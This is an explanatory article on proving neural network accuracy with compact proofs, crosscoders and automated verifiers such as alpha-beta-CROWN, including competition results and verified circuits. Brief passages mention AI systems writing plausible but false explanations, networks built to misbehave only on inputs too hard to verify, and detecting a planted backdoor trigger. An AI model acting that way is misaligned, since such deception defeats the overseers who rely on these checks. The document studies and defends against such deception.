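The theorem concerns a network's average score. Let *M* be the network and *D* a way of drawing an input *x* together with its correct answer *y*. Let *f*(*y*, *M*(*x*)) be the score for one answer, which here is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The theorem has the form

E[*f*(*y*, *M*(*x*))] ≥ *b*

where E stands for the average over draws from *D* and *b* is a definite number. With this score, the average is simply the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues make every possible input equally likely, so a bound of 0.95 means that the network answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly. This is a probabilistic guarantee with a tolerated failure rate of 1 − *b*.

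The proof consists of a computation, *C*, and a general argument, *Q*. The computation takes in a network's weights and returns a number. The argument establishes that, for every network *M′* of the same design,

*C*(*M′*) ≤ E[*f*(*y*, *M′*(*x*))]

so *C* may understate a network's accuracy but can never overstate it. Running *C* on the real network's weights then gives *b*. The complete proof is *Q* together with a record of every step of that run. The record is usually much longer than *Q*, so Gross and colleagues use the number of steps in the run as the length of the proof.

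Researchers use their understanding of the network to design *C*. If they have misunderstood the network, the bound is still valid, because *Q* covers all possible weights, but *C* returns a low number.

Two proofs require no understanding of the network. The first runs nothing and shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is a vacuous bound. The second, brute force, runs the network on every input and finds its exact accuracy. Between these extremes, running the network on 1% of the inputs can prove a lower bound of at most 1%, since the network might get all the others wrong. Without understanding, then, the bound can rise only in proportion to the work. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding could give a better bound for the same work, so they measured each proof by its length and by its tightness, which is the bound *b* divided by the true accuracy.

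### A network that finds the largest number

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough that checking every one by brute force can serve as a comparison. Each network has one attention head, no neurons and about 8,000 weights. The networks started from different random weights, and each trained on 384,000 random sequences. Their average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

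The network gives its answer at the last position. The attention head scores each number in the sequence, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to combine what it copies from each position. The last number also influences the answer through a direct path that bypasses the attention head. Gross and colleagues examined these parts one at a time.

The researchers found that the attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. In the sequence 20, 48, 50, 47, the 50 gets about 90% of the attention, the 48 about 8% and the 47 about 2%. The last number in the sequence and the order of the numbers have hardly any effect on these scores. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention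 scores that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

The head then copies what it attends to. Attending to 50, for example, raises the output score for 50 by about 22 more, on average, than the score for another number. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four random numbers is that small in only one sequence in 7,000. The direct path's contributions are around 2.5, usually too small to matter.

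Sequences with a narrow margin are the exception. In the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the other 47%. With average copying strength, 50 beats 49 by only about 1.5, and a small disturbance could reverse that. Real networks nearly always get such sequences right, but a proof has to rule out such a disturbance.

### How the account shortens the proof

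Brute force takes about 140 trillion (2^47) operations. The team's next proof takes about 34 million (2^25) and still establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. It needs fewer operations mainly because it shows that the network's behaviour on sequences with many different numbers follows from its behaviour on simpler ones.

To see why, ignore the order of the numbers. Call the largest number *m* and the last number *q*, and consider a wrong answer *j*. For each number *t* in the sequence, let *T*(*t*) be its attention weight before the weights are scaled to add up to one, multiplied by the amount by which copying *t*, together with the direct path, favours *j* over *m*. The network prefers *m* to *j* exactly when the *T* values for the four positions add up to less than zero. If the sequence contains *a*, *b*, *m* and *q*, then

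*T*(*a*) + *T*(*b*) + *T*(*m*) + *T*(*q*) = ½[2*T*(*a*) + *T*(*m*) + *T*(*q*)] + ½[2*T*(*b*) + *T*(*m*) + *T*(*q*)]

The brackets are the totals for the sequences *a*, *a*, *m*, *q* and *b*, *b*, *m*, *q*. If the network is right on both sequences, both brackets are negative, and so is their average. The network must then also be right on *a*, *b*, *m*, *q*.

*C* therefore needs to examine only sequences with at most three different numbers. There are 87,360 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and a smaller third one, each with a few variations in how often the third appears. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The proof also assumes the worst order for each set of numbers, which lowers the bound only slightly because order has little effect on these networks' output. The bound is still below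 the true accuracy because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever the network fails on one of the simpler sequences or in one of the possible orders.

The averaging argument holds for any transformer with one attention layer and no neurons, whatever it has learned. Much of the reduction in proof length therefore comes from the network's design, and relatively little from studying what these particular networks do. To shorten the proof further, the team had to use the rest of their account of how the networks work.

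The sub-cubic proof avoids working through every combination of three numbers. It relies on the finding that numbers well below the largest get almost no attention. A number five steps below the largest gets less than a four-hundredth as much, so *C* can treat all such numbers as a group and assume that the head copies them in the most harmful way possible. The last number has little effect on the answer, so *C* can calculate the worst contribution of the direct path once rather than for each combination. *C* counts sequences as wrong if their two largest numbers are too close together. This proof takes about 2^21 (2 million) operations and gives an average bound of 70.2%.

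Taking the worst case for each part separately can be too pessimistic, because the worst cases may not occur together. Suppose two parts contribute *y* and *z* − *y*, where *y* is either 0 or 10 and *z* is either 0 or 1. Their total is *z*, which is never below 0. Minimising them separately gives 0 and −10, a total of −10, because it uses *y* = 0 for the first part and *y* = 10 for the second. The remedy is to average the second part over *z*, which gives 0.5 − *y*, then add that average to the first part and subtract it from the second. The parts become 0.5 and *z* − 0.5, and their minimums add up to the correct answer, 0. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. Without it, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

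Another shortcut simplifies the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so a single pattern describes almost the whole table. In the average network, that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The following averages for the 151 networks show what is lost by using the shortcuts.

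| Proof by Gross and colleagues | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| The same, with a cheaper check on what the simplification leaves out | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

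The advantage over brute force grows quickly with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, there are about 10^36 possible sequences, and brute force would take around 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and shows that average accuracy is at least 88.4%. Random sampling estimates it at about 99.5%. Sampling takes less computation and gives a higher figure, but the proved bound does not depend on which sequences were sampled.

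### What 102 proofs showed about understanding

The team devised 102 versions of *C*, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic proof. To compare how much understanding each version uses, they defined its unexplained dimensionality. This is roughly the number of separate values the proof has to look up or calculate because the explanation does not supply them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 output scores to each of 64^4 sequences, so its unexplained dimensionality is 64^5, or 2^30. The cubic proof needs only a few tables of how pairs of numbers affect each other, which reduces this to about 2^14.

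Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Part of this relationship probably comes from the measure itself, since a proof with fewer values to look up will usually take fewer steps. Comparing networks is more informative. Among proofs that simplify the attention table in the same way, the bound was generally tighter for networks whose tables fitted the simple pattern more closely. These proofs were the same length, so the difference came from how faithful the explanation was. Even in the group of proofs where this relationship was clearest, the fit explained only about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

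Across all 102 versions, however, more understanding went with looser bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The bounds were looser because the researchers used understanding mainly to shorten proofs, and each simplification discarded some detail of the real network. A fair comparison has to consider both length and tightness. An explanation is better if it gives a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof.

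Writing the proofs also showed the team what they had not understood. They could not find a way to bound the copying table with little computation, so they had to multiply its matrices out in full. The network copies 64 different numbers through internal lists of only 32 values, and the team did not know how. Someone looking at the table would see a clear diagonal and might consider copying explained.

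Jason Gross, who led the project, had earlier helped to verify the encryption code behind secure websites. He told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he had started out wanting proofs about networks, but these turned out to be very hard to get, and the project became more about using proofs to grade explanations. He thinks this could be especially useful if AI systems produce the explanations. A system trained to write convincing explanations may learn to write plausible but false ones, whereas a short proof of a tight bound is much harder to fake.

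Even for these networks, the proofs bound only average accuracy. Filan objected that this is the wrong thing to bound if the worry is a rare catastrophe. Gross replied that his method divides the inputs into groups, bounds the worst result in each group and only then takes an average. The method could therefore easily be adapted to give some inputs more weight, or to try to prove that the network never fails, though the bounds might be much worse. The networks in the experiment usually do fail on some inputs, because their average accuracy is slightly below 100%, so for them a proof of no failures would usually be impossible.

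No proof checker confirmed the whole argument. Gross and his colleagues wrote *C* as an ordinary program and *Q* on paper, although he says that both could go into a proof assistant. *Q* is also about exact real numbers, while computers round their results. Completing the proof would require bounds on the rounding error in both *C* and the network. Gross and his colleagues expect that existing methods can supply these bounds, but left this to future work.

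### Why small errors become large ones

The most serious problem appeared when the researchers tried to shorten the proofs further. The attention table is the product of several matrices, and simplifying the finished table works well. Multiplying the matrices takes time, however, so they tried simplifying each one first. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but they had no account of how the errors combine and had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

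A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a signal passes through 100 components in turn, and an explanation describes each component correctly to within 1%. In the worst case, all the errors push the result in the same direction, and it is too large by a factor of

1.01^100 ≈ 2.70

which is an error of about 170%. If the errors are instead independent, with a typical size of 1% and no preferred direction, most of them cancel. Their variances add up, so the typical total is about

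√(100 × 0.01²) = 0.10

or 10%. With 1,000 components, the typical error would be about 32%, while the worst case would be about two million per cent. To keep the worst case for 100 components within 10%, the explanation would have to describe each component to within about 0.095%, which is more than ten times as accurate.

Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". "Structureless" means that the researchers can find no pattern in what the explanation leaves out, so they cannot prove that the errors cancel. Measurements may show that the errors do cancel on ordinary inputs, but a proof also has to cover inputs on which they might not. Assuming that the errors are independent would give much better figures, but the result would be an estimate that depends on that assumption, not a proof.

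In his conversation with Filan, Gross distinguished noise that does nothing useful from noise that comes from other circuits. Developers might be able to remove useless noise by training the network a little more. They can't remove another circuit's activity, because the network needs it for something else, so they would have to prove that it doesn't interfere. His example was random directions in a space with many dimensions, which are almost always nearly at right angles to each other and so hardly interfere. The obvious way to confirm this for a particular set is to compare every pair, which for a million directions means about 500 billion comparisons. A substantially faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the network's directions followed a pattern that made their overlap easy to bound.

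Features in superposition overlap in this way. A compact proof has to bound the combined effect of these overlaps on every input it covers, and a large network may contain an enormous number of them.

### Proofs for other small networks

Later studies applied the method to networks that are harder to understand. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used it to judge between competing explanations that two earlier teams had given for the same kind of network. These networks receive two reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that results from doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

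According to one account, each neuron sorts the reorderings into families and responds in nearly the same way to all members of a family. Wu and colleagues turned this account into a version of *C* and ran it on 100 trained networks, but it did not give a non-vacuous bound for any of them. The other account did not explain how the neurons work. Wu and colleagues then found further structure, which implies that an idealised version of the network treats all input pairs equivalently, so if it gets one pair right, it gets them all right.

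Their new version of *C* builds this idealised network, checks it with a single run, and calculates how far the real network's output scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than that difference, the real network must also give the right answer. The average bound was 50.4%, and the calculation took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

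The bound was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the rest. By inspecting the failures, the researchers found that they had not understood many of these networks, which did not work as the new explanation describes. Some, for instance, lacked neurons that the explanation requires. Among the 55% of networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%.

A more common test of an explanation is to intervene on parts of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. Wu and colleagues repeated one of the earlier teams' interventions on a network for which that team's explanation could not be right, and the results still supported the explanation. A tight bound is much stronger evidence than such results that an explanation is right. A vacuous bound is weaker evidence that an explanation is wrong, because the fault may lie in how it was translated into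 a proof. The account based on families of reorderings describes something real about the neurons, but not enough to determine the network's answers.

The transformers in the original experiment had no neurons, which are the hardest part of a network to compress into a short explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a layer of 512 neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves, but had checked what the neurons do only by trying every input.

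Yip and colleagues discovered that the neurons together approximate an integral, which is the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the areas of the rectangles add up to roughly

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *φ* runs over a full circle, *k* is the frequency of a wave and *c* is a possible answer. The right-hand side is greatest when *c* equals *a* + *b*, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The curve's slope also has a known limit, which restricts how far each rectangle can depart from the curve. Adding up these possible errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and it covers all pairs of inputs at once.

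For the network's four main frequencies, the proved limits on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Much of the gap arises because some rectangles overestimate the area while neighbouring ones underestimate it, and the team had no quick way to prove how far these errors cancel. Worst-case reasoning therefore gives loose limits even within a single layer whose purpose is clear. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 1 as non-vacuous. This is a low standard, since a naive method already gives 0.85. In other networks that fitted the explanation, the median limit was 0.40, about half the naive figure. These limits apply to the neuron layer's output and do not by themselves establish the accuracy of the whole network.

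### From toy tasks to a language model

All these proofs required people to study a particular kind of network and devise a *C* for it by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck and proposes using crosscoders to avoid it. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of many layers at once and rebuilds them all from a single list of features. In principle, a general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any network that has a crosscoder, so researchers wouldn't need a new argument for each kind of network.

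The proof begins by assuming that the crosscoder is exact and calculating the network's prediction error from the rebuilt activations at the last layer. It then has to limit how far the real activations can be from the rebuilt ones. Let *ε*_*l* be the limit at layer *l*. It satisfies

*ε*_*l* = *K*_*l* × *ε*_(*l*−1) + *δ*_*l*

Here *K*_*l* is the largest factor by which layer *l* can magnify a difference in its input, and *δ*_*l* is an upper bound on the new error that layer introduces. The calculation therefore includes the compounding of errors across layers. If every *K* were 3, an error in the first activations could grow 81-fold over four layers and about 10^19-fold over 40.

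New errors arise because features interact. A neuron that receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another has an activation of ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Treating the features separately and adding the results would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Considering every combination of features would take far too long, so the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others' contributions as possible error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total contribution at a neuron, so the possible error is large.

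The researchers tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. They trained crosscoders with an added penalty for interactions between features. The penalty raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty made the features no harder to interpret in tests where another language model labelled them.

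Even so, the proof gives no useful bound for the whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports non-vacuous bounds only within individual layers of neurons, and its treatment of attention is preliminary. A successful proof would also be narrower than the proofs about finding the largest number, because it would show only that the model predicts well on its training data, a fixed collection of texts, and would not cover every text a user might enter. The study may be most immediately useful for diagnosis. In a version of the model with a planted trigger that makes it repeat a hostile phrase, features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger words, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger.

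The published compact proofs that usefully bound a whole network's performance are therefore still limited to networks with one layer of attention heads or neurons, on tasks that a few lines of ordinary code could perform. The story-writing model is the most realistic network to which researchers have applied the method. It has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the networks that find the largest of four numbers, but it is still tiny by current standards. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a related approach that uses off-the-shelf verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with a vision model throughout a continuous range of inputs.

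Researchers disagree about whether compact proofs can ever cover large models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the original project but considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". It values the work as a step towards alternatives that do not require proof. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call scaling an open problem, but they also describe informative bounds for much larger models as a gold standard for explanations. Gross told Filan in March 2025 that he had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle.

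The results so far don't settle the matter, but they show that better explanations alone may not be enough. Yip and colleagues knew what their neurons were computing and still proved an error limit about ten times the real error. Gross proposes changing the network so that effects that happen to cancel on average instead cancel systematically, which a short proof can exploit. He was advising projects that aimed to suppress useless noise through further training, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on training networks to match their interpretations. ARC's pessimism is easier to accept when a network has to stay exactly as ordinary training left it than when its developers can change it.

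## What can automated verifiers prove about a network?

A neural network verifier takes a network's weights, a continuous region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It then either proves that no input in the region produces a forbidden output or finds one that does. Unlike compact proofs, verifiers don't depend on people working out how a particular kind of network computes its answers. They already handle some networks with millions of weights, though usually only over small regions.

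Write *f* for the network, *X* for the region and *B* for the set of forbidden outputs. The verifier tries to prove:

> For every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is not in *B*.

For an image classifier, *X* might contain every image whose pixel values are all within *ε* of those in a particular photograph of a cat, and *B* might contain every output that scores some other label at least as high as "cat".

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If each number may move up or down by at most one level, the region around the image contains up to 3^3072, or about 10^1,466, different images. A proof covers all of them, but they make up only about one in 10^5,932 of all possible images of that size, and the proof does not apply to the rest.

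### Bounding the output and splitting the region

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a verifier works. Let

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

with *x* between −1 and 1, and let the forbidden outputs be all values of *y* above 1.5. This network computes the size of *x* without its sign, so *y* never exceeds 1, but the verifier has to establish that from the weights.

Bound propagation carries a range of possible values forward through the network. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose to rule out an output of 1.5, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

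Branch-and-bound deals with this by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU gives 0, so *y* = *x* and is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU gives 0, so *y* = −*x* and is at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, which proves that *y* is at most 1 throughout it, and 1 is also the true maximum.

In a larger network, a verifier can split on any neuron, handling the inputs that make it active separately from those that leave it at zero. It doesn't need to split a neuron whose input stays on one side of zero throughout the region. A small region usually leaves fewer neurons to split, which is one reason proofs about small regions are easier.

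Better bounds also reduce the need for splitting. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the most successful verifier in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

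*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

The two *x* terms cancel, so the verifier gets the exact maximum without splitting anything. For a lower bound, it can use the line *az* with any slope *a* from 0 to 1. Slopes *a* and *b* for the two neurons give *y* ≥ (*a* − *b*)*x*. Equal slopes give the exact minimum, 0, but slopes of 1 and 0 give only −1. Alpha-beta-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes to tighten its bounds, and runs many of these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor.

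The lines still give loose bounds. At *x* = 0, they allow any *y* from 0 to 1, although the true value is 0. Later layers can loosen the bounds further, so verifying deep networks often requires splitting as well.

### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Each neuron that a verifier splits can double the number of cases. With *n* undecided neurons there may be 2^*n* cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method for solving an NP-complete problem has a running time that grows explosively in the worst case, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all.

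Their proof shows how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, gives a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or *c*" and asks whether any choice of true and false values meets them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. The network computes such a value for each of the *n* conditions and adds them up. Its output can reach *n* only if some choice meets every condition, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches *n* could solve every such puzzle quickly. Some extra neurons make sure that inputs between 0 and 1 can't be used to cheat.

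The result concerns the worst case, and ordinary networks may be much easier. The competition includes 100 networks that encode random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved them all. But worst cases matter more if someone builds a network to deceive, because they could make it misbehave only on inputs that solve a puzzle too hard for any verifier.

Katz and his colleagues also showed that useful proofs are possible despite the worst case. Their verifier, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when the repairs keep failing. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 hidden neurons, which were prototypes designed to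 advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

One of these properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. The formal version covers fast aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The proof therefore doesn't cover an aircraft 1,400 feet away.

### What the leading tools can handle

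Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 186 problems in the aircraft benchmark originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. In July 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and alpha-beta-CROWN often took two seconds or less. It proved that 139 of the properties hold and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Its results varied greatly between benchmarks.

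| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in an input | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
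| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but only 61.5% of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary, while the transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify. But transformers are also inherently harder to verify, because attention multiplies changing quantities together and passes them through a curved function. Straight lines fit this less well than they fit a ReLU, which is made of two straight pieces. The transformers in the benchmark have only two or three layers and were simplified further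 to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

The number of inputs matters more. The networks in the controller benchmark take two to six numbers that describe the state of a machine, and the property must hold for every state within the limits where the machine is supposed to operate. A verifier can therefore offer a strong guarantee for a small controller, one that doesn't depend on whether chosen examples are typical. Current tools can't do the same for images or long texts, which have far too many dimensions.

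A proof can leave out a lot when the input is language, as the chatbot benchmark shows. Its networks detect, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, the researchers reduce the list to 30 numbers, and a small network classifies it. To define a region, the researchers made many rewordings of a sentence, converted them in the same way, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier had to prove only that the small network gives every point in the box the right label.

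These proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample is a point in the box that the network gets wrong, but there may be no sentence that corresponds to it, so the 662 counterexamples can't be counted as 662 questions that would fool the chatbot.

### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and most report a result without a proof that a separate checker could confirm. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answers. They can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false claim that a property holds only if somebody finds a counterexample.

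One benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests for this with counterexamples that its designers planted where the usual search methods have trouble finding them. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave its only wrong answer in the main competition on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 8 of its 94 wrong answers there. The transformer benchmark is a much weaker test because its designers removed nearly all images with counterexamples. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proving all of the benchmark's 200 properties, far more than any other tool. That may be a real advance, but a broken verifier that approved everything would have had the same score.

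Like the compact proofs, many verifiers don't account for rounding. Because of rounding, a computer running the network may give slightly different outputs depending on the order of the calculations. A property that holds in exact arithmetic can therefore fail on a real machine when an output is close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

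AI can now write competitive verifiers, which makes independent checking more important. Vibecheck took second place. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers found no wrong answers among them. Ladner and his co-organisers would eventually like to require every tool to output a proof when it reports that a property holds. Users could then check the result independently, as they already can with proofs in Lean.

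### Circuits that provably match the model

Verifiers can also test the claims of interpretability research. Researchers usually check that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan use alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that a circuit agrees with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs.

A verifier normally examines one network, so the researchers combine the model and the circuit into one. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full model and feed both the same input *z*. In the copy, everything outside the circuit stays fixed at a constant, such as zero. The forbidden outputs are those in which the model's scores and the circuit's scores differ by more than a tolerance *δ*. If the verifier rules these out, it has proved that

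‖*f*_circuit(*z*) − *f*_model(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ*

for every *z* within a distance *ε* of the chosen inputs.

To find a circuit, the researchers started with the whole network and went through its components one by one, removing each only if the verifier could prove that the rest still matched the model. For comparison, they ran the same search using a test on sampled inputs instead of the verifier. They repeated both searches on 100 batches of images, then checked whether each circuit matched the model throughout the region.

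On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling did so, compared with 100% of the proved ones. For sampled circuits, the figure was 19.2% on handwritten digits and 9.5% for a network that helps aircraft steer along a taxiway. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) on CIFAR-10, against 16 for the sampled ones. But each search for a proved circuit took about 2,970 seconds, roughly 13,000 times as long as the 0.23 seconds for sampling.

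A sampled circuit that fails this test may still describe the network's behavior on ordinary images well, because the verifier searches for the worst point in the region, and that point might never occur by chance in a photograph. But a guarantee has to cover that point too, and the failures show that agreement on a sample is weak evidence of agreement even on nearly identical images.

Fixing the rest of the network at zero, a practice known as patching, is also somewhat arbitrary, because the network might never produce those zeros in normal use. Researchers sometimes use average activations instead, but that is also only one choice. Hadad and his co-authors define a patching-robust circuit as one that stays close to the model's answer on a chosen input *x* when the rest of the network is given the activations it would have on any input *z* in the region. To check this, they give *x* to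 the circuit and *z* to the full model, then copy the model's activations into the places outside the circuit. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with averages passed. The circuits found with the verifier all passed, but took about 90 minutes each.

These guarantees apply to small vision networks and show that a circuit agrees with the model only within small regions around chosen images. They don't show that the model's answers are right, since a circuit can faithfully reproduce a mistake. They also don't establish what the circuit's components mean.

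Finding the circuit also doesn't make the model easier to verify initially, because the verifier has to process both the full model and a copy of the circuit. Compact proofs, by contrast, use an explanation to avoid work. The circuit could be useful later if someone wants to prove several properties over the same region. If the circuit has a property by a margin large enough to absorb *δ*, the model must have it too, and the circuit may be easier to analyse.

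### When is a circuit small enough?

The whole network always matches itself, so a matching circuit is informative only if it leaves something out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Any value combined with itself therefore gives 0. The network combines six components:

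*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂ = 0

The repeated terms cancel, so the output *v*₁ ⊕ *v*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *v*₆ is always *x*₂. Several circuits reproduce it.

| Grade | Requirement for a matching circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the match | All six components, since removing *v*₁ breaks it |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
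| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | *v*₁ |

No single component can be removed from the circuit *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, but *v*₂ and *v*₃ can be removed together because *v*₁ alone is enough. Nothing can be removed from the circuit *v*₂, *v*₄ either, but it obtains *x*₂ by combining *x*₁ with *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, whereas *v*₁ passes *x*₂ on. Both circuits match the network on every possible input. So even when no components can be removed from a circuit, proving that it matches the network doesn't establish that it is the only correct explanation.

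Finding a circuit with a stronger grade of minimality generally takes more calls to the verifier. For a network with *n* components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of calls proportional to the logarithm of *n*, and finding a locally minimal one may take up to *n*². The one-by-one search takes about *n* calls and is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a matching circuit never stops it from matching. The toy network lacks this property, because adding *v*₂ to *v*₁ gives the wrong answer. The researchers show that the property holds if a circuit must be robust to both inputs and patching, and the allowed activations meet certain conditions.

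Under the same conditions, verifiers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for small groups of components where every matching circuit must include at least one member of each group. No matching circuit can then be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every group. In some runs, the circuit from the one-by-one search was exactly that size.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

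These searches are slow partly because the problem itself is hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of it for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, which are also a main component of transformers. One version is to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that reproduces the network's output on one known input. Even this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the logic puzzles above.

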